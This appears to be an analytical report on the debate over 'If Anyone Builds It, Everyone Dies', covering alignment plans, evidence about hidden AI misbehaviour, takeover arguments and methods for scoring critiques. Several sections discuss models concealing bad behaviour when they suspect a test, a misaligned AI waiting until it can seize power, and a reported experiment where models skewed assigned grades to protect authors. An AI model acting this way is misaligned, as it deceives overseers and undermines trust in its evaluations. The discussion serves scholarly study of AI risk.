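*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* first criticizes Elon Musk's plan for his company xAI to build a "truth-seeking" AI. It objects that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, so training a model to seek the truth will not make it care about truth. It then gives a proper counterexample by arguing that people would still die if the AI did care about truth above everything else, because healthy and happy humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

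The second plan is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposal to make AI submissive to people. Yudkowsky and Soares found that his presentation had too few specifics to criticise in detail. They answer more generally that a model's behaviour while it is weak reveals little about what it will pursue once it is much stronger.

The third is to have AI solve alignment, as OpenAI proposed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would have to outdo the best human researchers, because a merely human-level AI would be as stuck as people are, and that nobody could safely trust such a capable AI until alignment was solved. Some readers doubt that the work requires genius and think many reliable agents of ordinary ability might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, a worry that Bowkis and colleagues stated more precisely in 2026.

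*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises three objections to alignment plans, any of which is enough for a plan to fail: the plan may not work even on paper, it may work on paper but fail the first time anyone relies on it with a superintelligence, or the developers may be racing too hard to carry it out properly. Fixing a plan on paper answers only the first objection.

### Claims that people could check now

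Several of these claims concern people and AI systems that already exist:

| Claim | How someone could check it |
| --- | --- |
| Developers cannot give a model exactly the goals they choose | State a goal in advance, train for it, and try the model in unfamiliar situations |
| A model that recognises a test may hide bad behaviour | Compare what it does when it suspects a test and when it does not |
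| People cannot tell sound alignment proposals from flawed ones | Plant errors in proposals and count how many the reviewers find |
| Companies ignore warnings | Look at what they did after earlier ones |
| Good behaviour in a weak model reveals little about a strong one | Compare successive models, though never across the last and most important step |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone | No direct check |

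The first four claims make up much of the case against today's plans, so calling the whole book untestable would be an exaggeration. But Yudkowsky and Soares need the last two claims to predict extinction from a list of defects.

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" and that any disaster people survived would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that warnings are of little use to people who don't understand them. Its example is OceanGate, which took paying customers down to the wreck of the Titanic. When people doubted its carbon-fibre hull, the company pointed to the sensors monitoring it. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency,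 and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

The story also shows that an objection can be right long before the failure happens. The company's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, but he was applying established engineering. If AI alignment is still at the stage of alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, then critics of a plan lack established theory just as its developers do. Critics can fairly reply that it takes less theory to predict failure than success, since anyone could have safely predicted that every medieval recipe for turning lead into gold would fail. That reply supports the claim that a plan won't work much more than it supports the claim that the failure will be fatal.

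*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler's review of the book of the same name, explains how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. An ice cube will melt in a cup of water whatever its molecules do, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you even if you can't guess its moves. This is a good answer to critics who demand the exact story of how an AI would win. But people trust these two forecasts because they have watched a lot of ice melt and Stockfish has won a lot of games. We have no such experience with superintelligence, so forecasts about it have to depend on argument.

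### The charge that nothing could refute the book

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have not done that work. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their business gives them an obvious interest in the answer, which is a good reason to check their quotations and reasoning. But that interest doesn't refute their argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares have their own reputations at stake.

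The essay is more moderate than its title. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about systems that precede superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains over 2,000 words of fiction and almost no research. They compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

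Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, as Soares did in 2022. The critics answer that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in a model. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up in a culture where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

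Their last main argument is that developers can make AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as manufacturers did with cars and planes. They think there is a wide range of power between an AI that is powerless and one that could take over the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity.

The charge of unfalsifiability is harder to sustain than these objections. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. This evidence counts against the theory only if the theory does predict such plots, and in that case the theory is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could still argue that Yudkowsky and Soares made the prediction and later explained away its failure. They hint at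 this, but they would need to quote the earlier prediction.

They also say that the two never make clear predictions in advance, but Yudkowsky has made at least one checkable prediction. He and Paul Christiano bet on how soon AI would succeed at difficult mathematics, and Christiano, who had expected slower progress, lost. Another of Yudkowsky's expectations has done worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Jeffrey Ladish's view that Yudkowsky was "quite wrong" to think AI would pass quickly from village idiot to Einstein. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky was still more right than wrong, because the transition will probably take years, not decades. Both predictions were about the speed of progress, though, and the charge is much stronger when applied to predictions about what AI systems will want, which matter most to the book.

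### Ruling out arguments without experiments

Some readers of the essay objected to its standard of evidence. One said Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence. Another argued that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so people can study them in advance only by reasoning. This reader added that when researchers produce such dangerous behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss it as artificial.

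These readers are right that insisting on experiments is itself a choice that no experiment can show to be correct. A rule of ignoring every untested argument would have required OceanGate to ignore its director of marine operations. It would also exclude ARC's counterexamples to methods for eliciting latent knowledge, which anyone can follow on paper. But the readers overstate the demand for experiments. Barnett and colleagues devote a section of their essay to the theoretical arguments and reject them for theoretical reasons, such as the difference between a genome and a neural network.

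In another reply, which didn't rely on evidence, one reader thought it made little difference whether an AI's preferences were "alien", since a single human with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous to everyone who wanted something else. This weakens one of the essay's main arguments, that AI misbehaviour so far looks human.

Supporters of the book also answer the argument about gradual improvement with an analogy. Suppose a ruler who fears a coup gives a general only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general may have stayed loyal until then mainly because his army was too small. Barnett and colleagues are right that slow growth gives the ruler more time to learn about the general. Whether the ruler can learn enough depends on whether a disloyal general would give himself away early, and the two sides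 disagree about that.

### How much good behaviour should count

A little probability makes that disagreement easier to see. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that a critic is right about a dangerous flaw in an AI system. Then the system behaves well for a year. The critic had said that this was 90% likely even with the flaw, because the system would hide it or have no opportunity to act on it. Without the flaw, a good year was 95% likely. The chance that the critic is right is now

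(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 48.6%

Now suppose that the critic had expected constant trouble, and had given a good year only a 20% chance. The same year then leaves

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17.4%

The first critic has not argued unfairly. Both sides expected nearly the same thing to happen that year, so the year's events could do little to settle their argument, and neither side should claim them as a victory. Anyone who wants to know whether the first critic is right has to examine the premises: that training produces goals nobody chose, that a system with such goals would hide them, and that it could get away with acting on them. A critic who protects a forecast from the evidence in this way should give better arguments for those premises, because the forecast depends entirely on them.

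A bad year was 10% likely with the flaw and 5% likely without it, so one bad year would raise the chance that the first critic is right from 50% to about 67%. A critic who becomes more confident after a bad year has to become slightly less confident after each good one. Ten good years in a row would take the first critic from 50% to about 37%, if each year were an independent test. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to breaking the rule about good years. They list six kinds of AI misbehaviour as just what their theory predicts, but call language models "noisy sources of evidence" when the models are friendly. That can be consistent, since a good year is weaker evidence than a bad one, but only if a long run of friendliness gradually lowers their confidence.

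It also matters whether the other side's observations are independent. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and almost never catch it plotting. But if one model has a million conversations and no chance to seize power in any of them, that is closer to one observation than to a million.

It is also possible to be too suspicious of good behaviour. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says that because advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour, passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. That can be true while the pass is still good news, as these invented figures show:

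| Kind of model | Chance before the test | Chance that it passes | Chance after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 90% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Openly unsafe | 5% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe and hiding it | 5% | 99% | 5.4% |

The pass makes deception slightly more likely, but it lowers the overall chance that the model is unsafe, because it nearly rules out an openly unsafe model. A critic who mentions only the bottom row gives a misleading impression, even though the figure is accurate.

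### Two explanations of the same chatbot

Both sides cite the behavior of xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025. The company had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk later said Grok had been too eager to please.

Yudkowsky and Soares had finished the book by then, and they say on its website that the plan failed because nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI, the most basic reason they had given. They had predicted a failure, but not what kind or how soon. Four months later, Barnett and colleagues pointed out that Hitler was human, so the episode fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They cite no forecast they made before the event.

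The incident supports the claim that developers cannot reliably get the behaviour they want, at least on the first attempt, but it gives little support to the claim that the underlying drives are alien. Calling them human is too easy as well. People have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and murdered one another, so a theory of human drives could explain almost any misbehaviour after the fact. Barnett and colleagues consider some behaviour that looks alien, which appears when users give models very strange inputs designed to confuse them. They set it aside because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs. They may be right, but they criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on this sort of side assumption.

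A later experiment raises the same difficulty. A *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer added a finding from Anthropic that might count in the book's favour. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time, compared with 3% when they were told that a positive grade would lead to punishment.

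The models were apparently skewing their grades to protect the author. Yudkowsky and Soares could call that an unrequested drive that overrode the task, while Barnett and colleagues could call it mercy learned from human writing. To test these explanations, researchers could vary who faces the punishment, perhaps using a kind person, a cruel one and a copy of the grading model, and ask both sides to write down their predictions beforehand.

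### How sure the critics should be

Many of the book's reviewers accept the danger but dispute that disaster is certain. A LessWrong *Book Review* agrees with the title after limiting it to current methods and adding "probably". In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier says the case may be plausible without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but she "just can't see the argument that it's certain".

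The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that the book's story of an AI takeover strings together many improbable events, so its overall probability must be tiny. Five independent steps that each have an 80% chance do have only a 33% chance of all happening. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries many approaches and has backups, so it doesn't need every step to succeed. If it has three independent ways to win and each works half the time, at least one works 87.5% of the time.

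The same distinction applies to the whole book. Any one of the three weaknesses in a plan could be enough to produce a misaligned superintelligence, so together they make failure more likely than each would alone. But for everyone to die, the misaligned superintelligence must also be able to kill everyone and have reason to. If somebody gives failure an 87.5% chance and thinks it would be fatal 60% of the time, the chance that everyone dies is about 53%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a reader can accept most of the argument and still think the title overstates the risk.

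### What MacAskill did and did not write

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, reviewed the book on X. He thought several of its arguments were poor. He also said its proposal to stop companies from rushing ahead with AI was unlikely to happen and might be harmful. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%.

In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". MacAskill answered with a list of claims he said Bensinger had wrongly attributed to him. Two of them are easy to check against the review.

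- **MacAskill thinks that government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea.** He doesn't say this in the review, as another reader pointed out. Bensinger inferred it, because monitoring is central to the book's proposal and MacAskill had rejected the proposal as a whole. But MacAskill had also complained that the proposal distracted from "concrete technical and governance agendas", and monitoring could easily be one of those. He replied that he definitely disagreed with the claim, though he admitted to wording his sentence on the subject poorly.
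- **MacAskill wants to build superintelligence as fast as possible.** Bensinger relied on a passage about using AI labour to align the next generation of AI, and another in favour of a gradual approach to superintelligence. Neither recommends speed. MacAskill had even suggested in the review that governments could ban certain kinds of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks.

Both of Bensinger's descriptions of the text were wrong. The second was closer to MacAskill's own opinion than the review suggests, since MacAskill said in his reply that he leaned towards thinking faster progress at the moment would be mildly good. But he also wants progress to slow down later, when AI begins to improve itself, so "as fast as possible" was still wrong.

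Bensinger, who wants critics to pass the ideological Turing test, had marked his summary as his best understanding, and he put a notice at the top of the post when people objected. He later said he should have set out dilemmas, describing the problem MacAskill would face under each of the two views he might hold. This helps critics who can't tell which view an author holds, because they don't have to guess. Bensinger also thought MacAskill could have prevented the mistake by saying clearly that he wanted the option to slow AI down. That is fair, although MacAskill had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important".

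Both sides misread each other. One defender of MacAskill summarised the book's proposal as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Someone replied that the book suggests eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring. Each of those chips costs around $30,000, so the rule would not affect someone with an ordinary gaming computer. Mowshowitz also corrected Marcus for saying that the AI in the book wants to eliminate humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be indifferent to them.

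### Who has to prove what

MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the safety work people might do, including AI-assisted work, would not be enough. A commenter asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. Each was trying to put the burden of proof on the other side, but both sides have to support their claims. A flaw in the argument for near-certain disaster does not show that a superintelligence would be safe.

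Navaie proposes that people who claim a system is safe should provide stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation works this way, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't suggest the same number for AI, because nobody has the accident records needed to make it meaningful.

Navaie also started to measure how far alignment research is from this standard, with a pilot study of ten papers:

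| Practice | Papers that followed it | 95% interval for the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting of worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

The zero is striking but the sample is small. For no successes in n papers, the top of the interval Navaie used is

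3.84 / (n + 3.84)

which gives about 28% for ten papers. The planned full study has at least 30, and if those also included no independent verification, the figure would fall to about 11%. Navaie marked all ten papers alone, so nobody yet knows whether a second reader would have agreed, and the full study will use two. The interval covers only the luck of the sample and not errors in the marking.

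Another problem is that the measure counts a paper only if it cites an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Replications usually come after publication, so a well-verified paper could still score zero. The pilot is decent evidence that authors rarely arrange outside checks before they publish, but weaker evidence that nobody checks their work.

Demanding strong evidence from people who want to regulate can also do harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that opponents of action on tobacco and fossil fuels used calls for more evidence to delay it. They want early regulation to focus on producing evidence about AI's risks.

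The best argument on the other side is that a low standard for frightening claims would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Precautions have costs and risks too. MacAskill's example is a halt that stops the leading developers while others catch up, so that more companies are racing when development resumes. A simple calculation shows what each side needs to establish. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, q the chance that the halt would prevent it, L the loss, and C the cost of the halt, including any new dangers it creates. The halt is worth it if

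p × q × L > C

Suppose L is 1,000 times C. If p is 95%, the halt is worth it when q is above roughly 0.1%. If p is 5%, q has to be above 2%. So someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too pessimistic might still support a halt, and someone who agrees with them about the danger might oppose one that seemed certain to fail. Much of the argument about the book has been over p, but MacAskill's objections to the proposal concern q and C, so more evidence that AI is dangerous would not address them.

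Monitoring advanced chips requires less evidence to justify than stopping AI development, because it would cost much less. It would also make a later halt possible if the evidence became more alarming. Bensinger made this argument in his reply to MacAskill, who agreed that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

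## Scoring critiques: a contest and a dataset of expert ratings

Readers could check Bensinger's summary of MacAskill against the review, but they had no agreed way to rate his critique overall. Two groups have tried to score critiques. AI-Plans.com asked judges to mark contest entries, and a team of researchers rated hundreds of critiques using a written rubric.

### Five judges in December 2023

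In AI-Plans.com's December 2023 contest, the judges read critiques without seeing their authors' names and scored them out of ten, mostly for accuracy and communication. The judges, none of whom scored every entry, were Nate Soares, Ramana Kumar, Peter Park, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab.

Two entries concerned weak-to-strong generalisation, an experiment OpenAI had just published. Researchers train a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one to see whether it outperforms the weak one. The weak model represents people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. I'll call one entry the chess critique, after its most specific complaint. It praised OpenAI's paper for its modest claims but criticised the tests as inadequate and the one on chess as nearly irrelevant.

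The other, the flattery critique, was that the stronger model might learn to say whatever its supervisor would believe. This looks the same as honesty in every case the supervisor can check, which is also the difficulty with ARC's human simulator.

These are the marks for those two entries and three others. The first number in each pair is for accuracy and the second is for communication. Soares gave a single mark.

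| Entry | Kumar | Park | Segerie | Anonymous | Soares | Published mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences (first prize) | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5, 9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Cyborgism, a plan for people to do alignment research with language models (second prize) | – | 9.5, 9 | 7, 4 | – | 5 | 6.9 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation: chess critique (third prize) | 9, 9 | – | 7, 7 | 4, 6 | 2 | 6.3 |
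| Weak-to-strong generalisation: flattery critique | –, 5 | – | 4.5, 4 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* | – | declined | 8.5, 8 | – | 0 | 5.5 |

The chess critique got 9, 7 and 4 for accuracy, and 2 from Soares. The organisers averaged all the marks together, so a judge who gave two marks counted twice:

(9 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 4 + 6 + 2) / 7 ≈ 6.3

A bigger problem is that different judges marked different entries. Only Segerie and Soares marked both the second-prize and the third-prize entry. Their marks add up to 16 for each (7 + 4 + 5 and 7 + 7 + 2), so the two entries tied among the judges they shared. The Cyborgism entry came out ahead because Park marked it highly and the anonymous judge, who had given the chess critique low marks, did not mark it. The results also credit the Cyborgism entry to the two people who wrote the Cyborgism plan. If that is right,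 its 9.5 for accuracy is unsurprising, since they were describing their own plan.

### What the judges meant by accuracy

The comments show that the judges were answering different questions. Park's comments come closest to the accuracy test. He gave 8 to an entry on another paper because it "concisely explains the thrust of the paper's contribution and limitations". The anonymous judge was more interested in whether the critics were right, and gave the chess critique 4 for being "far too pessimistic", since it gave too little weight to OpenAI's finding that the stronger model does not simply copy its teacher's errors. Segerie gave it 7 and wrote, "I share this analysis". Kumar's 9 came without a comment, so its basis is unknown.

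Soares scored the critiques mostly on their relevance to the danger he worries about. He thought the chess critique was wrong about chess, but his main complaint was that it was superficial. He wanted it to cover how the method would bear on "notkilleveryoneism", a joking name for the work of stopping AI from killing everyone. He rated the flattery critique slightly higher because it was "at least trying to go for the deeper stuff". Segerie and the anonymous judge both rated it well below the chess critique, and Segerie found it unclear.

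The widest gap was over *Provably safe systems*. The entry argued that a proof about an AI system depends on a simplified picture of the world, much as Dickson argued eight months later. Segerie gave it 8.5 for accuracy and called it a good critique that could be more technical. Soares gave it 0, also under the heading of accuracy, because he thought it was the wrong critique. In his view the right one is that nobody can state a property of a capable AGI that, once proved, would convince us that it was safe. That may be a better objection, but a critic who chooses a worse one has not misdescribed the plan. (Park declined to mark this entry because Tegmark was his postdoctoral mentor.)

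In their published comments, the judges didn't mention a real problem with how the chess critique describes weak-to-strong generalisation. According to the critique, the hope is to train advanced models with less human effort. It mentions supervising more capable AI only in passing, although that was the purpose of the experiment.

With so few judges, the marks are poor evidence of which entries were best, but they are better evidence that "accuracy" needs a definition before anyone scores it. Soares had good reason to say that an entry missed the important risks, but a reader who sees "accuracy: 0" will conclude that the critic got the plan wrong.

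### Seven ratings

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) set out to define such terms much more carefully in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They were interested in questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof but that arguments can still help with, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. They expected people who disagree about the answer to agree more easily about whether a particular objection is good.

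Each item in the dataset pairs a short text, called a position, with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

| Rating | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
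| Dead weight | How much of the critique does nothing to criticise the position, so that 0 is best |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, taking centrality times strength as the starting point |

The product of centrality and strength measures how much damage the critique does. Somebody who was fully convinced of the position, and then read a critique with centrality c and strength s, should now believe it with confidence

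1 − c × s

One of the positions is in favor of approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. The reasons given are that the system is simple, stops similar candidates from splitting the vote, and lets people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique is that voters sometimes do have to think about strategy. Suppose Alice likes candidates A and B, slightly prefers A, and hates C. Her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A.

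Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.50, since the other advantages survive, and a strength of 0.67. The product is about 0.34, and her overall rating was 0.35. Three other people rated it too:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
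| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden seem to disagree about both centrality and strength, but when each rater's two scores are multiplied, the products are nearly the same. This happens often, because critics rarely state exactly which claim they are trying to refute. If the target is the claim that approval voting frees people from strategy, the critique partly refutes a fairly important claim. If the target is only the claim that strategy never matters, the critique almost completely refutes a less important one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product.

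Centrality also depends on how the parts of a position fit together. Suppose an alignment plan has two independent safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working, and needs only one of them. The plan has a 75% chance of success. A critic who proves that one safeguard is useless brings this down to 50%, so the centrality is

(0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 1/3

If the plan needed both safeguards, the same critique would defeat it and have a centrality of 1. A critic and a planner who argue about how serious a flaw is may each have a different one of these two plans in mind.

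### Where a straw man loses points

None of the seven ratings is for fairness. A critic who misrepresents a position loses points mainly on centrality. Under the rubric, raters should judge strength against the claim the critic attacks, even if that claim isn't in the position, and give low centrality in that case. In the rubric's example, the position is that an ability to remember everything makes AI agents "potentially very dangerous". The critic replies that such an agent isn't necessarily dangerous and describes a harmless one. The reply refutes a claim that isn't in the position, so it gets fairly high strength and very low centrality.

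The straw man of the imaginary rating plan would score similarly. If a critic claims that the plan assumes perfect raters and then proves that raters make mistakes, the critique might get 1 for strength and 0.05 for centrality, which gives a product of 0.05. Its correctness score should fall too, because raters count every statement in the critique, and the claim that the plan assumes perfect raters is false.

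But an honest critic who raises a trivial point also gets a low centrality score, so a low product does not show that anyone was unfair. And a critic who misdescribes a plan before making a good objection to it keeps most of the credit, because the rubric says that adding bad arguments to a good one should not normally reduce the product, although it should reduce correctness. This suits a reader who only wants to know whether the plan has a serious problem, but it is much less useful to a planner who has to correct the misdescription.

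Under the rubric, a critique is also somewhat weaker if a small and obvious change would rescue the position it attacks. The rubric makes an exception for proposed methods. For example, a critic who finds a loophole in an alignment technique should still score highly even if the loophole is easy to patch. Under this exception, the careful critic of the rating plan would keep the credit even after the planner agreed to run every program against a set of tests.

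The rules on ambiguity are harder on critics. When a position has several plausible readings, raters give extra weight to the reading on which the critique does worst. To earn a high score, a critic of OpenAI's 2022 plan would have to rebut most of its plausible versions, even though OpenAI had not chosen between them. A critic who says only that a claim is unjustified also scores poorly, unless the claim is obviously doubtful. For example, a critic who writes "The author has not shown that raters can check difficult answers" would need to give a reason to think that they can't.

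Raters are also supposed to read positions fairly literally. If a text argues for one thing but its author probably believes another, an attack on the unstated belief gets a centrality of 0. Soares could still have given the chess critique a low overall score under this rubric, but only by showing that the missing risks mattered to what OpenAI's paper claimed.

### An agreement test

To find out how much ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43, and a sixth rated 23. They worked without seeing one another's scores, then discussed their differences in writing and in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours. They could change their ratings only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed.

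The distance between two sets of ratings is a weighted sum, in which Δ means the difference between the two scores:

0.5 × Δ overall + 0.2 × Δ (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × Δ clarity + 0.1 × Δ correctness + 0.05 × Δ dead weight + 0.05 × Δ single issue

(When the person used as the standard rates clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other scores mean little for a critique that nobody can understand.) For the approval-voting critique, Cooper and Oesterheld differ by 0.06 overall and about 0.127 on the product, and agree on everything else. Their distance is

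0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.127 ≈ 0.055

The test compared everyone with the average of the final ratings. Each range runs from the closest rater to the furthest:

| Critiques | Raters before discussion | Raters after discussion | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 52 | 0.081–0.127 | 0.058–0.069 | 0.169 |
| Those that all six people rated | 0.064–0.149 | 0.044–0.065 | 0.153 |

Even before they talked, the raters were closer to the eventual average than GPT-5 was, and discussion brought them closer still. The comparison favors them slightly, because each person's final ratings are part of the average, and agreement after eight hours of conversation doesn't prove that they were right. But not all of the improvement came from discussion. Cooper cut her distance from 0.123 to 0.077 by going back over most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. She could consult AI models' ratings as she did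 so, but felt that they helped much less than the second reading.

Most of the large early gaps arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Some were about whether an argument was sound. Large gaps on correctness often came from bad estimates of how much of the critique was true, and were easy to fix. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Two raters could still give 0.35 and 0.65, which is a substantial difference on this scale.

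Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters continued to find each other's readings of the text implausible.

Another critique addressed the position that poverty limits only people's ability to use their freedom, not the freedom itself, because nobody is unfree unless someone else interferes. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it would be strange to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated it 0.35 overall, while the other three published ratings are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters differed over how convincing they found the example, and a closer reading of the text would not settle that.

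The last critique was of a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. It says that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall ratings range from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the objection was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write such a proposal must have thought of it. Critics of alignment plans face the same difficulty. One planner may not have considered that the AI might deceive its raters, while another may have started from that problem, and a short plan may not show which is true.

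Raters with opposite views on whether one critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This result matters most for judging fairness because it shows that people can sometimes assess an objection without first settling who is right.

### Whose judgement the ratings record

The raters were a small group of colleagues, though, and Cooper did most of the rating. In 2025 she had rated 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and she had rated all but 16 of the critiques, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). She and the three others who completed the agreement test all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at the time. People who work together may share assumptions that never show up as disagreement. Cooper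 and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

The positions also cover much more than alignment, including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and politics. Many are a single paragraph, and a short position and critique take 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Much of the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI was over which passages of a long paper counted, so high agreement about a paragraph on approval voting is only weak evidence that the same people would agree about a plan of that length. It would be useful to have people who had read the whole plan, including a few from each side, rate some of the critiques from the disputes in this report.

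### AI models as judges

If AI models could rate critiques as well as experts do, a planner could sort through hundreds of objections in an afternoon. Cooper and colleagues tested this with examples such as the following argument, which tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
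3. So Bertie ought to marry her.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks she is wrong can still accept it. The three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a better critique that points to the second premise, which in effect means that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and praised its precision. It had identified the first premise as only a description of a belief, but accepted the objection anyway.

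That was one of the model's largest errors. To measure performance more generally, Cooper and colleagues checked whether models ranked pairs of critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper. A model that gets the order wrong loses the difference between her two overall ratings, so misordering critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 loses only 0.02. GPT-5 did best in 2025, with an average loss of 0.080, against 0.173 for random guessing. Since random guesses are wrong half the time, a model that was always wrong would lose about 0.35, and GPT-5 lost a little under a quarter of that.

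Models have improved since then. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues built in collaboration with Anthropic, gives 60% of its weight to judging critiques. The rest is split equally between a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In August 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. Experts don't agree perfectly with one another, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge of critiques would score only about 85 on that part. With full marks on the other two parts, the ceiling for the whole index is

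0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

A model can make up for poor judgement of critiques with good decision theory, so its index score doesn't measure how well it judges critiques. But the best models were also well below the ceiling of 85 on judging critiques alone. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the ceiling around August 2027.

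Even a model that reached it could rate critiques too generously. As Epoch AI explains, the score for judging critiques is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 higher than the experts did would still get a perfect score. A planner who read only the critiques it rated above 0.5 would waste time on many that the experts rated 0.35.

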